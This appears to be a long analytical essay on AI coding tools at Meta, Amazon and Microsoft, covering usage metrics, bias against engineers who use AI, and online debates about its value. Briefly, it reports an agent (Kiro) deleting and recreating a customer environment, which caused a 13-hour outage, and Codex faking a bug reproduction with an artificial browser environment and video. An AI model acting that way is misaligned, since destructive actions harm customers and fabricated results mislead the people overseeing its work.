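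Meta's leaders had expected much more. In January they planned for agents to take over much of the work of thousands of employees and considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%. In May Mark Zuckerberg cancelled the second of two planned rounds of layoffs. SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026) traces this account to Katie Paul of Reuters, who used internal documents, recordings and more than twenty interviews.

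On 1 September, Meta executives Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan wrote in new guidance to engineers that Meta would not judge their impact by "AI adoption dashboards or token counts". They said managers should look at the quality of the output, the speed of the work and the difficulty of the problems. Agents already assisted with 93% of code changes, but they added that adoption wasn't itself the goal. These details come from *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, a Chinese summary by 龙 of The Information's story. At 93%, the adoption measure had probably lost most of its use for telling engineers apart.

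The new review criteria also dropped "usage of AI". Under them, good results "can be supported by AI or other means" (Pearl, 2026, *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*). Some employees told WIRED that the change was subtle but welcome, because they no longer felt they had to use AI where it made no sense.

A Meta spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that the company had always evaluated people on their contributions and had never used labels such as "AI Native" in performance evaluations. This doesn't contradict what the manager told Orosz, because the manager was talking about token counts, not labels.

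About two dozen former employees had already sued Meta in July over the May layoffs, saying that people on sick or family leave had been at a disadvantage because they couldn't build up any AI use while they were away. Meta denies this. If AI use is measured as a running total, someone who is away for three months of a six-month review period will have half the tokens of a colleague with the same daily habits, unless somebody corrects for the absence.

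Meta still wants its staff to use AI. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that Saba had asked engineers in July to write at least one code change a week with MetaCode, the company's own coding agent. The purpose was to improve Meta's models, so engineers helped by using MetaCode even if they found it inferior. In September the company was also encouraging staff to try Hatch, an experimental agent that uses more tokens than the ordinary tools. Pearl compares this to telling people they no longer need to fire so many bullets and then handing them a minigun. But Hatch is optional, and promoting a tool is consistent with refusing to grade people on how much they use it.

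### Amazon's outages

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's retail business had summoned engineers to discuss a run of outages. According to passages of the report quoted by Orosz, a briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many systems. The note listed several factors, including "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI for which the company hadn't yet fully worked out good practices and safeguards. From then on, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change.

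In a separate incident in mid-December 2025, engineers in Amazon's cloud business let Kiro change a system that customers use to work out their costs. Kiro's approach was to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon said that an employee, not the AI, had caused the interruption.

Orosz largely agrees with Amazon, because whoever runs an agent is responsible for limiting what it can do, and this one seems to have had overly broad permissions. He adds that engineers are still learning how agents fail and that Amazon was strongly encouraging them to use agents for as much as possible. Both accounts can be true, since an employee did give Kiro the access, and few employees would have deleted the whole environment in response to a routine request.

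The retail outages are harder to assess. If AI assists with 60% of changes and those changes are as safe as the others, about 60% of incidents caused by a change will involve AI. To show that AI made outages more likely, Amazon would need to compare the number of incidents per change with and without AI, among similar kinds of change. The briefing note shows that Amazon's managers considered AI a contributing factor, but how large a factor isn't public.

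The evidence that the usage goals caused outages is weaker still. Pressure to use agents may sometimes lead people to use them before anyone has worked out how to do it safely, but engineers who like agents also give them too much access even when they have no usage target.

The approval rule requires a senior engineer to spend time checking each junior colleague's AI-assisted change. It also gives juniors a reason not to mention that they used AI, even though the usage goals encourage them to mention it as often as possible.

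### Why set targets at all

Amazon and Meta had a reasonable case for setting goals for AI use.

Learning to use a tool takes time before it saves any. If an engineer needs 20 hours to learn to work well with an agent that then saves two hours a week, it takes ten weeks to recover the time spent learning. An engineer with a deadline every two weeks may never start. When company leaders set a usage goal, engineers have permission to be slower for a while, at least if managers adjust the deadlines too. Shah made a version of this argument at Meta, writing that AI should become "a habit, not a novelty" and that this meant putting training first.

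Engineers' opinions of the tools also go out of date. Someone who tried an agent in May 2025 could reasonably have given up on it, and would then have missed the improvement that the .NET team saw by that winter. Asking engineers who have stopped using a tool to try it again every week is a crude but effective way to update their opinions.

A few attempts are also weak evidence of how well a tool works. If an agent succeeds at half of an engineer's tasks, it will fail at the first three about one time in eight. At a company with 8,000 such engineers, about a thousand would start with three failures in a row, and many of them would presumably conclude that the tool was no good.

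Some evidence suggests that partial use brings little benefit. At the firm that ordered its engineers to double their output, light users had no measurable gains. An Amazon spokesperson similarly told Business Insider that the biggest gains came from using AI throughout the development process rather than only at isolated points, People Matters reports.

These arguments support asking everyone to use AI regularly for a while, but not ranking people by tokens, since engineers learn little from an agent doing pointless work. Amazon has since adopted "normalised deployments", a measure that tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This should be harder to inflate than a token count, although engineers could still split one deployment into several.

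### "A finding, not a failing"

On 27 October 2026 Amazon published a memo to its software engineers and their managers, with an introduction by Terk Terkowitz, one of its most senior engineers. The memo accompanied a new official description of the software engineer's job. Amazon's engineering leaders had debated how much the description should say about AI. They expected any account of good practice to look out of date within a year, so they based the description on engineers' effect on customers, the business and their teams (Terkowitz, 2026, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*).

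According to the memo, long-term results are the best thing to measure, but they come late and are hard to separate from other influences. Amazon had therefore sometimes counted tokens, use of AI tools, code changes and reviews instead. The memo calls these measures "deeply flawed", mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters". Treating them as targets could raise costs and make software more complicated. Counting lines of code, for instance, conflicts with Amazon's principle of "invent and simplify". Two months earlier, in an article the company published under the headline *I'm an Amazon SVP who hadn't coded in 25 years*, its head of human resources had boasted of 100,000 lines of code written with AI.

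The memo also contains the clearest permission to report failure that either company has given. It says that if an engineer's work doesn't benefit from current AI tools, "that is a finding, not a failing", and the engineer should document why, share it with colleagues, take it to their manager and look for solutions. According to the memo, someone who can explain where AI doesn't yet help is showing "the judgement we are asking for". This rejects the attitude the anonymous engineer had described to NPR a year earlier.

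But Amazon is keeping the flawed measures. Its leaders wrote that they "correlate well with the outputs that matter", because the teams that had embraced AI most were delivering more and those "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics" were falling behind. They concluded that it is appropriate to use the measures with care when thinking about one's career and the performance of one's organisation. They advised managers to find out why teams at the 10th percentile of AI adoption weren't using AI effectively, and to check that heavy use at the 90th percentile was producing results.

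Amazon gave no figures for the correlation, and it is weaker support for the measures than it seems. Part of it may be circular, because agents easily increase the number of code changes, which makes a team look productive by the "output metrics". *How frontier teams are reinventing AI-native development*, which sets out Amazon's approach, describes a surge in commits without a matching increase in the features that reach users. Busy periods could also explain part of the correlation, as in Microsoft's telemetry.

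Tokenmaxxing could also be common at Amazon even if the correlation is good. If engineers differed as much in the tokens they waste as in those they spend on real work, and the two were unrelated, the correlation between total tokens and tokens spent on work would still be about 0.71, which most people would call strong.

In *A finding, not a failing (Amazon)*, Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI, describes the tension in the memo: "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." Neely asks whether an engineer who reports that the tools don't help will end up in the percentile that managers are watching.

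When an engineer finds that agents can't do a task, the effect on the engineer's measured AI use depends on their other work. Two engineers at Amazon might both discover, for example, that agents can't fix a certain kind of timing bug. If one has plenty of other work and uses agents for most of it, that engineer's token count stays high and reporting the problem looks like good judgment. If the other works almost entirely on timing bugs and goes back to fixing them by hand, that engineer's AI use drops to nearly zero, even though the finding is just as useful to Amazon.

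In the best case, a manager who asks about low AI use has already read the explanation for it. The memo tells managers to find out why use is low but doesn't tell them to punish it. It also expects them to have done real work with AI themselves and to be able to name a task where it helped and one where it didn't, according to Sina's *重磅｜亚马逊更新工程师标准，AI领导力也要升级* (2026). A manager who has seen an agent fail is more likely to believe someone else who reports the same experience.

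The risk is greater with senior managers who compare teams across the company, because they may have only an adoption figure for each team and no time to read about timing bugs. If ratings at Amazon work anything like those the manager described at Meta, low use won't hurt an engineer with excellent results but will count against one whose results are already in doubt. An engineer whose results are in doubt therefore has the most to fear from reporting a failure, even accurately.

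Using a percentile adds to the problem, because some teams will always be in the lowest tenth. Even if all 2,100 Amazon teams ran agents daily, managers following the advice literally would still be asking about 210 of them why they weren't using AI effectively. With a fixed threshold, every team could at least get off the list.

The memo's wording also implies that the problem is temporary, since engineers must explain where AI does not "yet" help and work on solutions. That is often realistic given how fast the tools improve, but it creates more work for anyone who reports that AI does not help. The memo requires less of engineers who report a success, although heavy users must expect a check on their results.

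An engineer at Amazon can probably report with little risk that AI failed at a particular task, especially if they otherwise use it a lot. Reporting that AI doesn't help with their job as a whole is riskier. As Tilo points out, the memo leaves open whether the measures count in formal reviews or promotions, and engineers who don't know will tend to assume that they do. Amazon could remove much of the risk by attaching the written finding to the adoption figure wherever managers see that figure, or by leaving the affected work out of the calculation.

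## How colleagues judge engineers who use AI or avoid it

Engineers at Amazon and Meta had reason to worry that managers would think less of them for not using AI, while those at a large Chinese technology company had reason to worry about how colleagues would see their use of it.

Oguz Acar, Phyliss Jia Gai, Yanping Tu and Jiayi Hou described the problem in *Harvard Business Review* in August 2025, drawing on a longer paper by Gai, Hou and Tu. The company installed its own coding assistant, similar to GitHub Copilot, on every work device and promoted it throughout 2024. Çıtak reported in *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) that only 41% of the 28,698 engineers used it even once that year. The figure was 43% for men and 31% for women, and the gap had grown from four percentage points in the first month to twelve.

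### The same code with a different author

Gai and colleagues had 1,026 of the company's engineers, half of them women, review identical Python code. They told each reviewer, at random, that a man or a woman had written it, with or without AI. Reviewers rated the author's competence at an average of 6.80 on an 11-point scale if they thought no AI was involved, and 6.18, or 9% lower, if they thought it was. Their ratings of the code itself hardly differed. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) mistakenly reports the 9% difference as a lower rating of the code.

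The table shows how much the rating fell when reviewers believed the author had used AI. The last column gives the drop divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary.

| Reviewers | Author | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| All | Men | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| All | Women | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Had used the assistant | All | Not significant | 0.02 |
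| Had not used it | All | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Men who had not used it | Women | 1.79 | 0.89 |

The figures don't support Gai's statement to Canadian HR Reporter (*Competence penalty*) that male authors weren't penalised at all. If the four groups were about equal in size, chance alone would produce a drop as large as the men's only about 2% of the time. It would produce a gap this large between the men's and women's penalties about 9% of the time, so the extra penalty for women is likely but less certain than the penalty itself. The harshest figure, from male non-users judging women, also comes from a fairly small part of the sample.

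Some of the drop may be reasonable. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, told LeadDev that an engineer who uses AI is less likely to fully understand the code. Good code is also weaker evidence of its author's skill if a tool may have written most of it. But neither point justifies a larger drop for women, since the code and the description of the AI's help were the same for women and men. Reviewers also credited women with 35% of the AI-assisted work and men with 40%, although they had no information to justify the difference.

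The researchers surveyed 919 engineers to find out whether fear of such judgments kept people from using the assistant. They asked the engineers to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a manager who knew about their AI use would think less of their coding ability. Of those who expected almost no penalty, 61% used the assistant, compared with 33% of those who answered above 4.

Most engineers weren't very afraid of a manager's judgment, though. The average answer was 1.96 for women and 1.75 for men. Each extra point was associated with 24% lower odds of using the assistant, so a difference of 0.21 points would lower women's odds by about 6%. Across the company, women's odds of having used it were about 40% lower than men's. If these figures are comparable, this fear explains about a tenth of the gap. Even that estimate assumes that the fear reduced use, but engineers who already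 dislike a tool may be quicker to think that managers look down on it.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told LeadDev that the researchers seemed to assume that adoption was good. Engineers might have avoided the assistant because it wasn't very useful or because they worried about rare but serious mistakes.

### Has the penalty faded?

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested for the same penalty at Microsoft in October and November 2025. Each of 447 engineers reviewed four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied whether the supposed author was a junior or a principal engineer, and whether the commit message mentioned help from AI.

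The mention of AI made no detectable difference. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.03 lower on a standardised scale when AI was mentioned, with a 95% range from 0.13 lower to 0.06 higher. The penalty found at the Chinese company would be about 0.28 on the same scale. Reviewers did rate junior authors 0.18 lower for competence than principal engineers, and they thought the same code was less readable and less secure when it came from a junior author.

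Butler and colleagues think the AI penalty didn't appear because 97.8% of the participants used AI to write code themselves. That fits the earlier experiment, in which engineers who had used the assistant didn't mark anyone down for using AI. If the remaining 2.2% at Microsoft took off 0.9 points, as non-users did at the Chinese company, the average penalty would be only 0.02 points, too small for an experiment of this size to detect. The average can therefore fall almost to zero while non-users still mark engineers down for using AI, and an engineer whose usual reviewer is a non-user would still get lower ratings.

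But some participants may have missed the mention of AI. The author's job title appeared in a header next to a name and picture, whereas AI use was mentioned in one sentence of the commit message. Butler and colleagues didn't ask whether participants had noticed it. In the written feedback, 12% of comments on code with the AI sentence mentioned AI, compared with 3% of the others, so at least some participants had noticed. If fewer than about 46% did, the result would still be compatible with a penalty as large as the one found at the Chinese company. The names and pictures were also deliberately gender-neutral, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty is still larger for women.

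Other evidence suggests that the penalty may last. Butler and colleagues cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, in which people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. The loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology. These results may not apply to the Microsoft engineers, who used AI every day, because people who like technology don't necessarily use AI that often.

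Programmers in open-source projects have become more willing to credit AI. In *The AI Attribution Paradox*, Kraishan (2025) examined 14,300 GitHub commits and found that the share explicitly crediting an AI tool rose from almost nothing in early 2024 to 40% by late 2025. Commits with explicit credit received 23% more questions from other developers, but no more hostility.

Some of this openness is probably automatic, since Claude Code and other agents now add co-author lines by default. Kraishan found explicit credit in 80.5% of commits involving Claude but only 9.0% of those involving Copilot. He found the commits by searching for the names of AI tools, so he would have missed those by engineers who hid their AI use completely.

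### Two engineers on the same team

Colleagues may also misjudge why someone uses AI a lot or hardly at all. To find out why usage differs, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, interviewed 54 developers in 27 pairs. The members of each pair had the same manager, job level and main programming language, but one used GitHub Copilot much more than the other. The company appears to be Microsoft, where most of the authors worked. According to its telemetry for April and May 2025, the typical infrequent user used Copilot on 5.5 days and the typical frequent user on 33.

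The researchers interviewed the infrequent user first and then asked the frequent user how they dealt with the same obstacles. They didn't tell either person that they were also interviewing a teammate.

Frequent users tended to talk about Copilot as a collaborator. They discussed plans with it, expected to correct its work, and tried it on tasks they weren't sure it could do. Infrequent users more often saw it as a feature of the editor, like search or code completion. One found it "about as useful to me as a stack overflow search". A teammate used Copilot to write the repetitive parts of the team's many tests.

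The two groups also responded differently to failure. One infrequent user asked the agent to edit about 15 files in similar ways, got code that didn't compile, and went back to making the changes by hand. A teammate had also started with prompts that were too short, but learned to explain the goal, what they had already tried and how it had failed.

The study doesn't show that the infrequent users should change their attitude. An engineer may see the tool as a collaborator because it has worked well for them, rather than the other way round. Miller and colleagues also didn't measure how much either group got done. Going back to the slow method after a failed attempt is sensible if another attempt would probably take more time than it saves. Because the telemetry covered only Copilot, someone who used a different AI tool all day would have counted as an infrequent user.

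The two types can also be hard to tell apart. Miller and colleagues quote one participant as an example of cautious use, limited to what others had already tried, and elsewhere quote the same person as a keen learner who read blog posts and watched videos about prompting.

### What their teams did

Both kinds of user wanted examples from their own codebase. General training was plentiful. In some weeks, one developer had more than ten meetings about learning AI, too many to attend. On another team, a colleague shared their screen and showed, prompt by prompt, how to have an agent build a kind of interface component the team often needed. Both interviewees from that team mentioned the demonstration, and one called it very helpful.

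Some teams had an enthusiast whom others could ask, or a regular session for comparing prompts. Some organisations set aside a few days each semester for learning. Elsewhere people learned alone. One developer never exchanged tips with colleagues and said "we all just kind of sit here", assuming that everyone else could use the tool.

Miller and colleagues recommend these practices to other companies, along with "AI Fridays" for experiments. They base this on participants finding such practices useful, and didn't compare results between teams with and without them. Team habits can't fully explain who uses AI, because every team in the study had one frequent and one infrequent user.

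### The productivity pressure paradox

Several developers said that managers expected them to work faster because they had AI, but that managers gave them no time to learn how to use it. Miller and colleagues call this the "productivity pressure paradox", because the pressure to work faster prevents the learning that would make developers faster.

In a hypothetical example, an engineer working by hand takes four hours per task and finishes ten in a 40-hour week. A manager who assumes that AI speeds everyone up raises the goal to eleven, which would take 44 hours by hand. A few days of practice with an agent might cut each task to 3.2 hours and all eleven to about 35. But the engineer can't spare those days, so they keep working by hand and miss the goal. The manager might then conclude that the engineer needs more pressure.

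One participant called this a "chicken or egg problem". Another had tried Copilot a few times, found it discouraging, and under deadline pressure decided "let me just get this done and then I'll get to it".

Performance measures can have the same effect. In *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026), a participant said that developers hesitated to try AI tools "because it makes them appear less productive".

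Higher demands don't always backfire. When the mid-sized firm ordered its engineers to double their output, they did, but the firm also gave them unlimited tools and encouraged experiments, which is roughly the support that Miller and colleagues say is missing elsewhere. Their interviews can show that developers feel caught in the paradox, but can't measure how much output companies lose because of it.

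### Hidden successes and hidden failures

Engineers who expect colleagues or managers to judge them will be careful about what they report. They have a reason to hide successes with AI if using it looks like weakness, and failures if avoiding it looks backward.

Colleagues' judgements can affect which engineers talk about an AI tool, and so how useful it appears, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a tool helps 50 engineers at a company and is useless to another 50. If colleagues see using AI as a sign of weakness, perhaps 20 of the engineers it helps and 40 of the others talk about their experience, so only a third of the reports are favourable. If colleagues see avoiding AI as backward, the numbers might be reversed, and two thirds would be favourable.

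There is reasonable evidence that people hide their successes with AI. Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, interviewed 19 professionals, some of them in IT, who used AI at least once a week. Participants saw removing the telltale signs of AI from their work as a mark of expertise, but doing so made it harder for colleagues to learn from them. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 53% of employees didn't tell their employer that they used AI. Hidden use can also make the difference between users and supposed non-users look smaller than it is.

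Evidence that engineers hide failures is less direct. Usage targets give them a motive to do so, and the Google employees who backed Steve Yegge's criticism did so anonymously. Miller and colleagues made sure that co-workers couldn't identify the infrequent users, and warned that the company's enthusiasm for AI might have influenced people's answers. Butler and colleagues found that participants at Microsoft were very comfortable with managers knowing that they used AI to write code (6.17 on a 7-point scale). But they didn't ask how comfortable participants would be with a manager knowing that they didn't use it, which might have been the more revealing question in late 2025.

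Both biases can exist at the same company. The Chinese firm had a team dedicated to promoting its assistant, while many engineers thought less of colleagues who used it. An engineer there could have had good reason to praise the assistant to that team but not mention using it to a sceptical reviewer. The biases wouldn't cancel out, because executives would hear about too many successes and the sceptics would hear about too few.

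Companies could make engineers label AI-assisted work, but Gai warned in Canadian HR Reporter that people who expect a penalty may avoid AI or lie about using it. She suggested removing the label or giving it a more positive meaning. Laura McDonough of the Future Skills Centre, a Canadian research organisation, disagreed because she thought disclosure was still important while there were few agreed rules. Reviewers can also use the label to decide when to check that the author understands the change.

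Telemetry can reveal use that engineers don't mention, at least in the tools it covers, but it can't show whether the tool helped. Someone has to ask the engineers that, in a setting where either answer is safe. Miller and colleagues suggest that people share both "AI wins" and "AI fails" at a team's regular short meetings. If everyone brings one of each, nobody stands out for admitting a failure, though some people will probably bring trivial ones.

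## How reports of success and failure are questioned online

Engineers who say little at work about where AI helped or failed them can speak more freely online, usually under a pseudonym. But strangers who read their reports can't see the code or watch them use the tool, so they ask questions. Some questions would help explain why a tool works for one engineer and not another, while others mostly give the asker a reason to ignore the report.

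### What engineers report

In *Ask HN*, bjackman (2025) asked Hacker News readers on 26 May 2025 whether anyone else was struggling to get value out of AI coding tools. bjackman used them every day for throwaway scripts, debugging and questions about unfamiliar languages, and they saved a lot of time, but they almost never helped with the core of the job. Cursor, Google's Jules and OpenAI's Codex could all write working code, but getting code that bjackman was willing to maintain and "put my name on" took longer than writing it by hand.

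Several people who answered made a similar distinction. One felt 100 times as productive on new projects with no existing code, but found the tools "pretty useless" for whole features in existing systems once the easy part was done.

In March, svara (2026) tried to get better answers in *Ask HN* by asking people to give their tools, type of project, team size and experience. One reply came from someone at a publicly traded "household name" with fewer than 5,000 employees, where leaders wanted AI to generate all of the company's code within a year. This person wrote that the company had the same successes and failures as everyone else, but that it had pushed out people who disagreed with the goal.

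Another engineer in that thread had to merge a feature that a different team had almost instantly produced with AI. The code ignored the main project's design and contained a lot of unnecessary error checking, so cutting it down and reworking it took more than a week. The team that produced the feature could honestly report a success even though the engineer who merged it could report losing a week.

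*AI from the perspective of a software developer, year-end 2025* (voltairesviceroy, 2025) gives a more detailed favourable account. The developer, who was modernising a reporting tool from the 1990s, rated AI's usefulness at 7 out of 10 for translating the old database code, 8 for the user interface and 2 for Excel templates, and estimated an overall gain in speed of about 50%. Of that gain, only 10 percentage points went into working faster and doing more, while 20 went into better design and automation and 20 into "dark leisure", which included writing most of the article at work.

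Some people changed their minds about AI coding tools. In a Hacker News thread that bigwheels (2026) started in January 2026, a programmer called Macha described two years of disappointment. Macha said ChatGPT was wrong more than 70% of the time in 2023 and 2024, and that code completion in early 2025 kept guessing wrong about what Macha was doing. By late 2025, agents could handle narrow, mechanical changes. In early 2026, Macha could finally describe a feature, let an agent write it, and then review and refine the result.

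In January 2026, a senior engineer in Silicon Valley told the computer scientist and author Cal Newport that Claude Code had changed his job overnight and that a week's task now took two days. Newport reports in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* that the engineer wrote again later in the year to say that features he had generated with Claude Code had crashed his company's product twice. His boss had threatened to fire him if it happened again, and he had gone back to writing most of his code by hand.

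Hardly anyone in these threads says how many attempts produced a usable change. One engineer reviewed code from Claude's chat version, which couldn't look through the company's files, and wrote that 75% of the time the code worked only for the case in the prompt. That figure sounds like an impression rather than a count. In a May 2025 discussion of a post by minimaxir, someone objected that figures of 95% and 70% accuracy were invented and asked, "How did you measure that". Another commenter there put accuracy at 99.9% for suitable problems.

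The threads are also a poor guide to what most engineers experience. A commenter in *There's a thru-line to commentary from experienced programmers on working with LLMs* said that people who get a modest benefit tend not to post about it, while those at both extremes keep posting. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed thousands of blog posts and Reddit threads for *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, and warn that such sources contain too many vocal early adopters, too much advocacy by vendors, and hindsight from people who have just had an incident. Newport's correspondent might be an example of the last, since he described two crashes but not how many features had caused no trouble.

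### What people ask about failures

When people report failure, the first reply is often that they used the wrong model. bjackman couldn't remember which model Cursor had used, and one critic wrote that this "throws all credibility out the window". Another pointed out that OpenAI had never released the "o4" that bjackman named, and concluded that the model must have been the weaker o4-mini. When moi2388 complained in August 2025 that AI wrote spaghetti code, someone replied, "It's like we live in different worlds", and asked which model moi2388 meant.

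It is often fair to ask which model someone used. One of voltairesviceroy's colleagues gave a hard problem to a weak free model, without much idea of how to break it down, and afterwards dismissed AI as a fad. A manager who complained about made-up answers was using the basic version of ChatGPT and didn't know a better one existed. Even specialists can be mistaken about which model they are using. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu quotes Max Bittker, whose company builds training environments for AI, on how easily people praise a new model and then discover they were "still using the old model the whole time".

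*Let’s talk about LLMs*, a web developer's essay of April 2026, says that advocates dismiss unfavourable studies for testing older models or older ways of working. It argues that if the latest model is the real breakthrough, people who said the same about earlier models were wrong, so there is little reason to believe them now.

That argument is too strong. Different people made those claims about different work, and a tool can become useful for new websites a year before it is useful for old banking software. After two years of hearing that the tools were now revolutionary, Macha found one worth using, but still sympathised with anyone who stops listening after hearing "it works now" for the sixth time. The person who says a new model is better usually isn't the one who spends hours testing it thoroughly.

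The second reply is that the failure is a "skill issue", or that the person is "holding it wrong". Skill does matter, but this reply doesn't tell the person what to change. Some of the advice in bjackman's thread was specific enough to try. One person asked whether bjackman had written a rules file, so that the agent wouldn't need reminding about the formatter and the coding style.

Two days after bjackman's post, Willison (2025) wondered whether he got more out of AI than other people did because nearly all of his code had automated tests. He resolved to ask about the "health of their test suite" when people complained. Engineers with poor tests would learn something from the question, and if engineers with excellent tests still failed, Willison would have a reason to doubt his explanation. bjackman evidently had some tests, since one of the complaints was having to tell the agent to make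 them pass.

bjackman's friends gave the third reply, that "your standards are too high". So did a programmer with 36 years of experience, who recommended treating the AI like a bright intern and concentrating on whether the code would be maintainable. Whether this is fair depends on the complaint. Irrelevant comments are partly a matter of taste. An agent that refactors most of a file but forgets a function has made a mistake by anyone's standards, and code that breaks the repository's style rules may not get through review however relaxed its author is. It would be more useful to ask which of the corrections a colleague would also have required.

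### What people ask about successes

People who report success are often asked whether their work was easy. In bjackman's thread, one sceptic joked that people who are 100 times as productive are multiplying 100 by a small number. Another wrote that AI mostly helped inexperienced developers and people who think more code solves hard problems, then admitted to being "anti-LLM by choice".

The kind of work makes a large difference. One reader of Newport's essay had once written to him about how much they loved Claude Code, which they had mostly used to build a new project of their own. When they used it on a complicated reinsurance system at work, they had to redo most of the tasks, and the biggest change worked for one case and broke all the others. Whether the project is new or old is therefore one of the best questions to ask about these reports. Time saved on new projects still counts,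 such as three days saved on boilerplate.

A more serious objection is that satisfied users can't see the defects. Newport's correspondent couldn't at first. He said that AI-written code looks reasonable but contains bugs that are hard to spot, and that it is easy to skip careful review when everyone is trying to work ten times as fast. His January report was probably accurate about how quickly he finished tasks, but it came too early to include the crashes.

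Convincing evidence can also be false. In 2025 Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it named a plausible one and produced a video of the feature working before that change and failing after it. Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result. Luu also looked into why some people rave about AI-written tests while others find them nearly worthless. The enthusiasts turned out to have done almost no testing before, so the tests were a big improvement for them.

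A fair way to question a report of success is to ask how the person would know if the code were bad, since readers can judge from the answer how much checking was done. In the January 2026 thread, someone asked Willison, who had described AI-written code as exactly what he wanted, "You verified each line?" He replied that he had looked closely enough to rule out architectural mistakes and nasty surprises, and would have been happy to write the code himself.

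Asked whether anyone had ever got an AI to write code that did exactly what they wanted, the same sceptic said no, because mashing up other people's code from the web didn't count as writing code. No evidence could change that answer. The other person then suggested that the sceptic was, deep down, afraid of being wrong, and by that stage neither was discussing whether the code worked.

Some commenters have something to sell. One, in bjackman's thread, disclosed that they sold a coding agent and promised that within three months it would make complex changes at least as well as a human. Another reader asked what made them so confident. Sceptics can also have a stake, if they have built careers on skills that AI might make less valuable.

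Finally, sceptics ask why these supposedly superhuman engineers aren't destroying their competitors. This is a good reply to someone who claims to be 100 times as productive at everything, but a much weaker one to someone who claims a gain of 50%. Companies also need customers and people who know the market, and faster coding supplies neither. Some of the gain may never reach the employer. For example, voltairesviceroy's employer would see little of a 50% gain if most of it went into tidier code and writing articles.

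### When no answer would count

A question such as "Which model did you use?" can be fair or dismissive, depending on who asks it. It is fair if the asker would take a reported failure more seriously after learning that it involved the best model available, and dismissive if they would instead say "wait for the next one."

A little probability makes this more precise. Suppose a reader hears that an agent failed on an engineer's code and thinks there is a 40% chance that the best current model would fail there too. The reader asks which model the engineer used, and expects to hear about an old one half the time. If "an old one" would lower the estimate to 20%, then "the current one" has to raise it to 60%, because

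0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%

If a bad answer to a question about a report would make a reader believe it less, a good answer has to make them believe it more. Suppose a reader is 40% confident in a report, and would drop to 20% after a bad answer but stay at 40% after a good one. If the reader thinks both answers are equally likely, they expect to end up at 30%, so they have effectively decided to believe the report less before hearing the reply.

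Sceptics can make the same mistake. A sceptic might ask an enthusiastic engineer whether the project is new, then dismiss the work as trivial if it is, or assume the engineer missed the defects if the project is old and complicated. Neither answer gives the sceptic a reason to change their mind.

People can usually find out which kind of question they are asking by saying in advance what would persuade them. A sentence like "If it was a current model and it could run your tests, I'd agree that's a real failure" is quick to write and makes it harder to add a new condition later. Some replies don't ask a question, such as Demis Hassabis's suggestion that Steve Yegge's friend at Google do some actual work.

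### The experimenter's regress

In bjackman's thread, one commenter was "absolutely convinced" that people who don't become more productive with AI either don't know how to use it or work on very niche problems. Another was "absolutely convinced" that people who do become more productive either weren't productive before or don't know enough to see how bad the output is. The second commenter had already written elsewhere in the thread that both sides were "basically just accusing the other of not getting it".

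The sociologist Harry Collins described a similar problem in science in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that his instruments had detected gravitational waves. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors were good, but they could judge a detector only by whether it gave the correct result, which was what they disagreed about. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress.

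Applied to coding tools, the circular argument is that skilled users get good results, so an engineer who got bad results isn't skilled, and the failure isn't evidence about the tool. If good results are the only accepted proof of skill, then by definition no competent person can fail.

This rule gives every tool a perfect score. Suppose 100 engineers try a tool and it works for 10 of them. The rule classes those 10 as competent and the other 90 as not, so the tool works for 100% of competent users. If it had worked for 90, the result would still be 100%. A company deciding whether to buy the tool would learn nothing from the score. The opposite rule, that anyone competent would have noticed the defects, gives every tool a score of zero.

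Advocates can reasonably reply that there are other ways to show skill. The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin made a version of this argument against Collins. Scientists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength. If the detector picks up the signal, they have evidence that it works before they look for anything new. Collins answered that calibration helps only if the artificial signal is similar enough to the real one.

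An engineer can run an equivalent test by trying tasks that other people have already completed with the same tool. If the engineer succeeds at those but fails on their own codebase, the failure is hard to blame on general incompetence. Newport's reinsurance developer did something similar by accident, succeeding on a new project and failing on an old one, so the codebase is a more likely explanation than skill. bjackman's successes with scripts and debugging are weaker evidence, because an agent in a large repository needs different handling from a chatbot that answers questions. This is Collins's objection again, and a reason to choose practice tasks that resemble the real work.

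Collins also studied scientists trying to build a new kind of laser, who had no such trouble deciding who had succeeded, because a working laser could burn concrete. Judging software is often more like judging the laser than detecting gravitational waves. If an engineer writes tests before the agent starts, and the agent's code fails them, the failure doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the engineer. Tests help less with bjackman's complaint, because the code often worked and the disagreement was about whether anyone should have to maintain it.

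### Showing the work

A session transcript shows others what the engineer asked for and where the agent went wrong. When strangers mocked the agent used by Microsoft's .NET team for not building its code, the session logs already showed that it had tried to. A transcript can also support the claim that the engineer lacked skill, if it shows that the engineer never told the agent about a rule it then broke.

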